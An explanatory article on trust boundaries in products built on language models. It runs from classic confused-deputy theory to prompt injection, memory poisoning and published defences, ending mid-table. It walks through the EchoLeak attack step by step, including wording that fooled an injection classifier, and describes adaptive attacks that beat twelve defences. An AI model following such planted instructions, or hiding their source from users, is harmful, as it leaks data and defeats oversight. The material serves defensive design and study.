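# Trust boundaries in software built around generative AI

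## What a trust boundary is, and what changes when the model runs the product

In computer security, a trust boundary is a point in a system where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, so the receiving side has to check what arrives. Examples include the boundaries between the public internet and a company's private network, between two programs on the same machine, and between an ordinary program and the core of the operating system. According to threat-modelling material from Tufts University, calls across a trust boundary often need authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing whether they are allowed to), and incoming data may need to be validated or blocked.

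Products built on generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) have all of these boundaries and more. How many more depends on the model's job. When a model drafts summaries for an employee, it is a supporting feature, and ordinary code and staff still do most of the checking. But a model that takes in the messages, picks the actions and writes the code is the main component, and the product then loses much of the checking that people did without thinking and so never wrote down.

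### A web form and its database

Suppose a customer of an online shop uses a web form to change a delivery address. The browser sends the text to the shop's server, which builds a command in SQL, the language the shop's database accepts, and the database carries it out. There are two trust boundaries here, one between the browser and the server and one between the server and the database. Anyone on the internet can send anything to the server, so the server has to check what it receives. The database takes commands only from the server's account, so it has to check that each command came from that account.

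*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". In the shop, the customer is one principal and the server's database account is another. A principal's privileges are the things it may do. The customer may change one address, while the server's account may change all of them, so the server must check that the record belongs to the logged-in customer before using its wider privileges on the customer's behalf.

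The server must also prevent the database from running the customer's text as a command. If the server pastes the text into the SQL, a customer can word an "address" so that the database runs part of it. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The server sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

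The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break the security of the whole system. In the shop, it includes the operating system, the database engine, the login code and the few lines of code that match customers to records. It excludes the browser, because a customer who tampers with their browser still can't get other customers' addresses. "Trusted" means that the system depends on a component, not that the component is known to deserve trust, so designers try to keep the set small enough to examine.

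A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its privileges by someone who lacks them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to specify which applied to a given write. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and permit its use. A user without a token for the billing file could not have directed the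 compiler to write to it.

### The parts of a product built on a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its context is all the text it gets for one response: instructions, user messages, documents, tool results and stored memory. The system prompt is the part of the context that holds the developer's standing instructions, such as "you answer questions for a furniture shop". In retrieval, ordinary software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the context.

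A tool call is a structured request, such as a database query or a payment, that the model makes and ordinary software carries out. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It chooses a tool call, receives the result in its context, and chooses again until the task ends. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the field similarly, as models that act on users' behalf by calling tools repeatedly.

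The model receives all of its context as one stream. David C (2025), writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, points out that a database engine distinguishes instructions from data, while a language model only predicts the next token. The parameterised query therefore has no exact counterpart in language models, and text that a model should treat as data can change what it does, an attack called prompt injection. The harm depends on what the model is connected to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

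### One support product, built twice

In version A of the shop's customer-support desk, a customer fills in a ticket. The support software stores the ticket, then puts its text into a model's context with an instruction to summarise it. The summary appears on a staff member's screen beside the original ticket. The staff member reads both, looks up the order, and issues or declines a refund using a personal login.

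That makes four boundaries: the ticket entering the company, the ticket's text entering the model's context, the summary going from the model to the screen, and the staff member's commands entering the order and payment systems. The first and last existed before the company added the model.

Version B has no staff member in the process. The model reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds, replies to customers, and writes the scripts that produce the weekly refund report. This version has eight trust boundaries.

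| Crossing in version B | What happened there in version A |
|---|---|
| 1. Email enters the company | The same crossing, through the ticket form |
| 2. Email text enters the context | The same crossing |
| 3. The model's lookup request goes to the order database | A staff member searched under a personal login |
| 4. The order record enters the context | A staff member read the record on a screen |
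| 5. The model's refund request goes to the payment system | A staff member decided, then pressed the button |
| 6. The reply goes to the customer | A staff member wrote it |
| 7. A new script goes to the server that will run it | A developer wrote the report, outside the support product |
| 8. The running script queries the sales database | The developer's script did so, after a colleague had read it |

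Another analyst might split or merge some of these, and using a model hosted by an outside company adds another boundary to both versions. The total matters less than the right-hand column. Order records contain text that customers typed, such as delivery notes, so a stranger's words can also enter the context through crossing 4. This crossing is easy to miss because the order database belongs to the shop and looks safe.

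In version A, the staff member acted as a security control at crossings 3 to 6, though probably nobody at the shop thought of it that way. If the summary read "customer qualifies for a full refund", the staff member could check the ticket and see that this was only the customer's opinion. Anyone asking about another person's order had to get past a staff member who might wonder why. Refunds went through one employee's login, so they were subject to any limit the employer had set on it and could be issued only as fast as one person could work. The payment log recorded that employee's name.

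Designers of agent software have begun to count the human operator as a trusted component. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, includes the operator in the trusted computing base when the operator accepts an approval. By that definition, the staff member in version A was already part of the base. Version B removes the staff member, and unless somebody builds a replacement, the model takes over that role. The model is also more exposed there, because agents that face public channels receive more untrusted input than agents inside an organisation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

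The human check is imperfect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists people among the weak links of any secure design, because they misunderstand permission prompts and set policies too loosely. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) also describes over-reliance, where people accept a model's results because doing so saves time and effort. A staff member who refunds whatever the summary recommends makes version A work much like version B, even though diagrams of the product stay the same.

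Version B also has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. The model holds the shop's authority to refund and works from text that a customer wrote. David C thinks this deputy is worse than a classical confused deputy because engineers can repair the classical kind, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does. He recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, a model with a customer's email in its context could view that customer's orders and ask for a refund, as the customer could on the shop's website, but something other than the model would have to grant the refund.

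### Is the model inside the trusted computing base?

The designer of version B has to decide whether the product's security may depend on the model behaving well, which would put the model inside the trusted computing base. Otherwise, the product must stay secure however the model behaves.

Christodorescu and colleagues found that many agentic systems place the model inside the trust boundary. They compare this to a processor whose no-execute bit, which stops the machine from running data as code, works only with some probability. Memory protection depends on that bit working every time. If a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it lets through. Nor can anyone prove that the model will always enforce a rule, as engineers sometimes can for a small piece of conventional code.

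*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a later paper from largely the same group, puts the model outside the trust boundary. The trusted side contains the host operating system, the sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach), the written policy, and the reference monitor (a small deterministic check that every action must pass). The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker that these components must withstand, much as an operating system must withstand any request from a hostile program. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) draws the same boundary. It allows a model's output to be arbitrarily unpredictable, provided that the output cannot cause any effect without passing through deterministic enforcement.

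*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a systematisation of existing research, seems to treat the model as both trusted and untrusted. Its trusted computing base includes the "core model weights and system prompt", along with the sandboxes, the store of secrets and the index of the company's private documents. (The weights are the numbers, set by training, that define the model.) Yet in the same passage the paper calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation before they run.

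The two statements mostly stop conflicting if one is about tampering with the model's files and the other is about what the model produces when those files are intact. Someone who swaps the weights or rewrites the system prompt changes every reply to every customer, so the shop should guard those files as closely as its passwords. But a model with genuine weights and an untouched system prompt can still turn a malicious email into a bad refund request, so the shop should check the request too.

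Some of it remains, though, because if the checks on the output were sufficient, swapped weights could not cause a forbidden action either, and there would be no reason to list them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this stricter position. It does not rule out a hidden backdoor in the model's parameters, and it calls for a security argument that holds whichever model is in place. Listing the weights means conceding that part of what the operator wants to protect depends on the model.

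In Version B, whether the model is inside the base depends on the rule. Ordinary code can enforce the rule that a refund never exceeds the price of the order and goes only to the card that paid, whichever model is used, so the model is outside the base for that rule. Another rule is that customers get refunds only for goods that arrived damaged. No field in the database records whether they did, so the model judges from the customer's description, and if it judges wrongly, the rule has failed. The model is therefore inside the base for this rule, whatever the architecture document shows. It is sensible to check each rule separately, then reduce what depends on the model by capping the sums it can refund alone or sending doubtful cases to a person. A shop may also accept the remaining losses as a cost, as shops already do with some dishonest returns.

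Designs that try to automate such judgements run into the same limit. *Agent Operating Systems* keeps classifiers, the programs that sort content into categories such as "sensitive", outside its trusted computing base, but grants that some policy decisions may depend on them. When they do, the deterministic part enforces a verdict whose correctness it cannot guarantee. *AgentKernel* (2026) puts two classifiers built on language models inside its trusted computing base, one to filter what reaches the agent and one to judge the agent's actions. The paper concedes that nobody has yet established how well they withstand attack in this role, and that the base as a whole is large.

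### Drawing the product before building it

Threat modelling means working out, preferably at the design stage, what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Analysts commonly begin with a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists the four kinds of element in such a diagram: external entities, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. In version B, the customer is an external entity, the model and the payment service are processes, and the order database is a data store. Dashed red lines usually mark the trust boundaries.

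The analyst then goes through a checklist for each element. The best known is STRIDE, whose six categories Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines: spoofing (a false claim of identity), tampering, repudiation (acting and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Applying it to version B reveals several threats. An email's sender address may be false, which is spoofing. A refund that the customer had no right to order is an elevation of privilege. Repudiation is a problem if the payment log records only the product's own account, because nobody can later establish which email led to the refund. A reply that includes another customer's order is information disclosure.

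STRIDE is weaker on failures that need no attacker, such as a refund granted under a returns policy that the model made up. Shostack holds that data-flow diagrams need no extension for language models and that STRIDE should still cover the whole system. For the parts that involve the model, he adds a second checklist, PHANTOM-B, whose eight prompts include hallucination, over-reliance and answers that no one can explain. Jedrzejewski and colleagues find the existing tools immature and unsuited to threats specific to language models, and they want a new or adapted method. The two approaches differ little in practice, since their own method also begins with a data-flow diagram and may use STRIDE. There is little evidence on which checklist finds more threats. Their early trial used ChatGPT on one simple application, and they report that the field has no agreed benchmark for the quality of a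 threat model. With either approach, the diagram is worth having a person check. Shostack recalls a student who judged a model-drawn diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

These methods mostly handle the question of the trusted computing base by drawing the model as a separate process and distrusting it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, advises architects to treat a language model as a potential threat actor and deny it anything they would deny an attacker. That advice is too strict for version B to follow literally, because a support desk that cannot touch orders or refunds is useless. But it does force the designer to justify each privilege, and it would be hard to justify letting a script-writing model delete sales records.

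Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* directs attention to the step that assembles the context, which it treats as a security boundary, and to where the product requires human approval and how it enforces that requirement. It also recommends ranking threats by impact alone, instead of impact multiplied by likelihood, and using likelihood to shape the response. This is because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. A generated script that wipes a shop's sales database would therefore rank above a mistaken refund for a lamp, even if the mistaken refund happens every week and the deletion never happens.

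## How untrusted text reaches the model

In version B of the support desk, text from strangers enters the context by two routes, the customer's email and the delivery notes in the order record. Other products have more routes, which differ in who can write to them and how long the text stays there.

### The channels into the context

| Channel | Who can write to it | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|
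| User messages | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | The conversation |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add or edit a file in the collection | Until somebody removes the file |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | As long as the mailbox keeps it |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often people who comment there | As long as the page stays up |
| Tool results | Anyone who can fill in a field that the tool returns | The rest of the task, and longer in the underlying database |
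| Images | Whoever made the picture, or the sign or screen in it | As long as the message or file that carries it |
| Stored memory | The model or its memory software, working from text in any other channel | Until somebody deletes the entry |

For agents that write code, the files in a repository are one more source of this kind.

Even an employee's messages can contain untrusted text, because users pass on what other people wrote. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, so that the visitor pastes the addition into ChatGPT along with the rest. Email can reach the model without the user pasting anything. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both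 the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

An agent's software usually adds each tool result to the context and leaves it there. *AgentSys* (2026) defines such an agent's context at each step as the previous context plus the newest record. Text that arrives at step 3 of a 20-step task is therefore part of the model's input at all 17 remaining steps.

Images may reach the model directly, or optical character recognition (OCR) software may convert them to text first. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) points out that developers often assume this text is neutral and treat it much like the user's own prompt, although it may come from a stranger's picture. Caches create a similar gap because stored text can re-enter a product without being checked again.

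### How an application assembles a prompt

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a lamp arrived broken. The support software builds the model's input, starting with the system prompt, which states that the model works for the shop and may refund damaged goods. It adds descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes about the customer, and the passages of the returns policy that retrieval found. Then it adds the email, perhaps between delimiters, such as a pair of tags that show where the outside text starts and stops. Each part also gets a role label, a special marker that identifies the text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model. Finally, a tokeniser turns everything, labels included, into one sequence of numbers.

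The model continues that sequence token by token. If it makes a tool call, the application appends the result under a tool label before running the model again.

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), role labels began as words like "User:" and "Assistant:" that people typed so that early models would answer a question instead of continuing with another one. Developers later replaced the typed words with markers that only software inserts, and trained models to rank system text above user messages and to treat tool results as information, never as orders. A customer normally can't put a genuine system marker into an email, but the marker is still a token in the sequence, and it influences the reply only as much as the model's training makes it.

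A database handles the boundary differently. With a parameterised query, it parses the command while the slot for the customer's new address is still empty, which limits the command to updating one column in one row. The database fills the slot only after parsing, so if the address contains a complete SQL command, the database stores it as an address and doesn't run it. This works for every possible string, so nobody has to predict what attackers will write.

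A language model has no equivalent step. It may process the system prompt first, but it doesn't compile the prompt into a fixed program with a slot for the email. Every token of the reply depends on both the system prompt and the email. A database can store an address without interpreting it, but the support desk needs the model to interpret the email, so a slot like the database's would defeat the purpose.

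### How the idea developed

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate text that contained an instruction to ignore the request and output something else. The model followed the instruction in the text. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He compared it to SQL injection because developers built prompts by joining strings, the way careless programmers build SQL commands.

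Willison wanted an interface with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted instructions and input separately, but text in the input could still override the instructions. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after the first post, Willison admitted that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. By April 2023, he had come to think that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

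Goodside attacked a model he was using himself, but Greshake and colleagues described an attack by someone with no access to the model. In this attack, which they called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the product is likely to pick it up, and the victim is an ordinary user who asks an ordinary question. The researchers tried it on Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, as well as on code-completion tools and applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser, and instructions on the page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them.

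Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also predicted worms, which would spread when an assistant that reads and sends email passed the planted text to another assistant. Their demonstrations were individual examples that showed the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked.

### Measuring how well models separate instructions from data

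A model can treat data as instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client using Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They told the model to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email about a team-building event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

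To measure this, they created 9,160 test items, each with a task, a text to process and a short extra question called a probe. In one item, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in the output if the model only judged the tone of the passage, so if it does appear, the model has almost certainly answered the probe.

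The researchers ran every item twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the probe among the data, where it should not. The separation score is the share of probes answered as instructions that the model did not also answer as data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are instructions, and 20 of those same 80 when they are data, its score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score about zero.

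Without special measures, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Gemma-2B scored highest but was also the worst at answering probes that really were instructions, answering only 36.7% of them. Larger models did not do better. GPT-3.5 scored 56.6% and GPT-4 only 20.8%, possibly because a more capable model can more easily do both tasks at once.

These figures probably understate the models' abilities, because the researchers put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, and models are trained to answer users. When a prompt stated which part was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%. It still answered hundreds of probes it should not have answered, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers used GPT-4 to write part of the test. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, raised the average score of the seven open models from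 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of genuine instructions they carried out fell from 67.8% to 50%.

All nine models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The experiment still shows that prompts and training can change separation substantially, and that a high score can come partly from a model following fewer instructions of any kind.

### Are models "inherently confusable"?

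In December 2025, David C called models "inherently confusable" because a next-token predictor, unlike a database, has no distinction between instructions and data for a defence to enforce. In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. He concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection.

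If nothing in the design keeps data from acting as instructions, nobody can guarantee from the design alone that text in an untested email won't do so. Filters, delimiters and training can make the problem rarer, and David C recommends some of them, but he warns against products that claim to stop it.

GPT-4's improvement with a better prompt shows that models do not necessarily ignore labels. The phrase "only ever next token" describes what a model outputs, and does not by itself settle whether models treat instructions and data differently. A system that outputs one token at a time could still process the two differently before producing each token.

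Designers can also build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. In a standard model, a token starts out as the same list of numbers, its embedding, wherever it occurs. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed this for several open models. When the application marks a token as data, the software rotates each successive pair of numbers in its embedding by 90 degrees. The model therefore receives every token with an indication of whether it is data, and nothing written in an email can change that. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of ordinary models trained on the same examples, and injection attacks succeeded less often but did not stop.

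So the missing distinction is a property of current designs, and adding it helps. It doesn't restore the database's guarantee, because the model still has to learn what to do with the signal. Work by Ye and colleagues suggests that models can learn this poorly. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to recognise the effect of each role label. Every label enclosed the same web text, so the probes could not learn from the wording. The researchers then labelled user-style messages as tool results. In four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the probes still rated the text as 76% to 88% "user" and at most about 20% "tool", so the wording outweighed the label. Larger models may behave differently.

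I would put the difficulty elsewhere for a product like the support desk: even perfect separation would leave much of it unsolved.

The email "please refund my lamp" is data, and it is also a request that the shop wants the product to act on. The customer is entitled to that refund but not to a refund for somebody else's lamp, and marking text as instructions or data cannot establish what a customer is entitled to. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they don't stop a customer from entering a false address.

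David C's advice therefore still holds even if his premise weakens. He tells developers to assume that an attacker may gain whatever access the model's tools have, and to look for another technology if the product can't tolerate the remaining risk. Microsoft likewise advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few had defences. David C fears that products with generative AI will repeat this pattern.

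### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and chat history. Outsiders cannot query it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract data from it anyway by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the researchers' own account. The attack crossed six boundaries:

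1. From the internet into the mailbox. The email was plain text with no malicious attachment, so ordinary mail security had little reason to stop it.
2. Past the injection filter. Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded theirs as if for the human recipient, and the classifier let the email through.
3. From the mailbox into the context. Nothing happened until an employee asked Copilot a work question. Retrieval then selected the email as relevant, which the researchers had made more likely by covering many workplace topics in it, and placed it alongside internal material.
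4. From the outsider's text to the company's data. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information from the rest of its context.
5. From the model to the screen. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing them. A web address containing the sensitive information stayed in the answer.
6. From the browser to the attacker. The address was for an image, which browsers load automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request, and it delivered the data.

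The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that did need a click. A phishing email led Copilot to search the inbox and put what it found into a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

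Microsoft had controls at crossings 2, 5 and 6 that each missed a case, but Ravia's account mentions none at crossing 4. Aim Labs calls the failure at crossing 4 an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison's exchange with Baibhav Bista produced a rule, which David C recommends, that would have blocked it by reducing the model's privileges to those of the email's sender. But the rule would also stop Copilot from combining a client's email with the company's files, which employees want it to do. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study that relies heavily on Aim Labs' account, note the same drawback to keeping outside emails away from internal documents.

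Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations rated the loss of confidentiality as high and assumed that the attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. Much of the difference arises because Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, and so crossed a security boundary, while the US scorers did not.

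Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production AI system. Researchers took the data, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace on its own network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

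### Injection through stored memory

The EchoLeak email could affect only the answers for which the system retrieved it. Planted text that gets into an agent's memory can affect its work after the original email is gone. *MemoryDojo* (2026) illustrates this with an email that tells an agent to send an invoice to an outsider. An agent without memory may leak that one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the instruction as the user's preference and apply it to every future invoice.

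Storing text in memory can also hide who wrote it. Memory software summarizes what the agent has read, so a stranger's "send copies to this address" may become "the user wants copies sent to this address". When the software later adds that note to the context, the note looks like something the user said.

An attacker does not need access to the agent. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) studies attackers who only publish web content and wait for an agent to read it. In the attacks that *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines, the planted text at first only alters the agent's memory. The harm appears in a later session, when the agent handles files, runs code or calls tools. A person who reviewed only the first session could easily conclude the task had gone normally.

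Some ordinary businesses also write to assistants' memory. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries hidden in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. These included instructions for the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Clicking the button sends the hidden prompt to the assistant as the user's own message, so even a model that followed role labels perfectly would give that prompt the user's authority.

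Existing defences against prompt injection cover these attacks only partly, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). But the design of the memory also matters. In the *MemoryDojo* experiments, poisoning succeeded far more often with some memory systems than with others. Schwarz recommends attaching provenance, a record of where text came from, to each part of the context, and checking text before it enters memory. If a customer emails to say that refunds should go to a new card, the support desk would then store this as the customer's claim, with the email's date and sender, rather than as a fact about the account.

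## How well models resist instructions hidden in their inputs

A label that records who wrote a piece of text protects the shop only if the model takes account of it. Developers can make this more likely by changing the model, or by changing or screening what it reads. These methods all work by lowering the share of attacks that succeed, and how low that share gets depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic has published attack success rates for one of its models, Claude Opus 5, that range from under 1% to over 90%.

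### What each defence changes

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. They show it conversations in which, for example, a web page contains an instruction to do something the system prompt forbids, and they reinforce replies that follow the system prompt. The trained model still has to identify where each passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's wording can affect this judgment more than the label marking its source. The model also has to decide when to act on a request from a low-ranking source, such as a customer's email.

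Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defenses that change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model which part to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on the request. Both are easy to add, but neither stops the model from acting on the untrusted text, and the model must still judge how that text bears on the task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a common attack that gets past sandwiching by presenting the harmful action as a step that the user's own task requires.

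Fine-tuning against injections means training the model on examples of the attack. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes planting instructions in simulated web content and rewarding the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they look official or urgent. After training, the model has to recognise attacks that resemble none of its examples.

A screening classifier checks incoming text before it reaches the main model and blocks or flags whatever looks like an injection. This leaves the main model unchanged but moves part of the judgement to a second model, which may lack information about the task the text belongs to. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one text that got past a detector read like a dull office rule about record-keeping. A classifier strict enough to catch that would also stop some harmless mail, perhaps from a customer who writes "ignore my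 last message and refund the other card".

Screening can still greatly reduce successful attacks. In browser tests where an automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded when it had no safeguards. The rate was 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. Anthropic wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

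### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most papers proposing such defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They usually tested the defence against a fixed list of known attack texts, or a generic automated attack that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions argued that such tests are misleading because attackers will adapt to the defence they face.

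The researchers tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored them against the defended system, kept the promising ones, and used the scores to write better ones. One version used gradients, which show how small changes to the input shift a model's output. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, and a search version had a language model modify the best texts found so far. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

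Two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The other ten mainly address prompt injection. The percentages in the table are the shares of test cases in which the automated attacker reached its goal.

| Defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% for both (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
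| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that software has optimised | 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on adversarial examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model against injections | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tunes the model against injections in agent tasks | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
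| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Success in every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

MELON detects injected instructions by running the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless one, to summarise the tool results from the first. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request can't be the cause, so the tool results probably contain an injection. The attacker beat this with texts that triggered the harmful call only in the first run. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the word. It missed texts that redefined the task but still let the model repeat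 the word.

Against the fine-tuned models, the attacker succeeded mostly by imitating a system prompt, which fits Ye and colleagues' findings on wording and role labels. Nasr and colleagues compare the result to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the latest version of the model, and then only to the kind of attack used in training.

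The table does not rank the defences, because the team mostly tested each one on its original benchmark, so the scores aren't comparable. The attacker also had advantages that a stranger writing to a shop would lack, such as ample computing power and, when attacking a classifier, access to its confidence score after each try. The team tested whether anyone could break these defences but did not determine how much effort that takes.

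The human competitors had only limited information and feedback, but they broke every defence the team gave them. On a subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, since they are easy to add and stop some careless attackers.

### What the 2026 system cards report

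A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan took 1,130 attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that worked on several models.

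A single attempt to make Opus 5 follow hidden instructions had a 0.2% chance of success, and 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. For the previous version, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, was at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the others ran as offered to the public, with any safeguards their developers had included.

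These scores come from a fixed list of attacks, though, and change when the list does. In September, Anthropic's card for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, used an enlarged benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5 scored 4.8% within 15 attempts, more than twice its July figure. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%.

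Anthropic tested Opus 5 against prompt injection in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of training, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acted, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of the environments. With safeguards on, none succeeded. The safeguards were a filter that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic also uses the classifier for automated approval in its coding product. Opus 5 resisted every attempt only with these safeguards, though a headline in The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers.

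Results varied most in coding. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains against earlier Claude models in the same 40 scenarios that the test uses, then gets 200 attempts at each. For the September card, Gray Swan also supplied a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results with reasoning switched on. "Filter" means inspecting tool results, without the classifier on tool calls.

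| Model | Older attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
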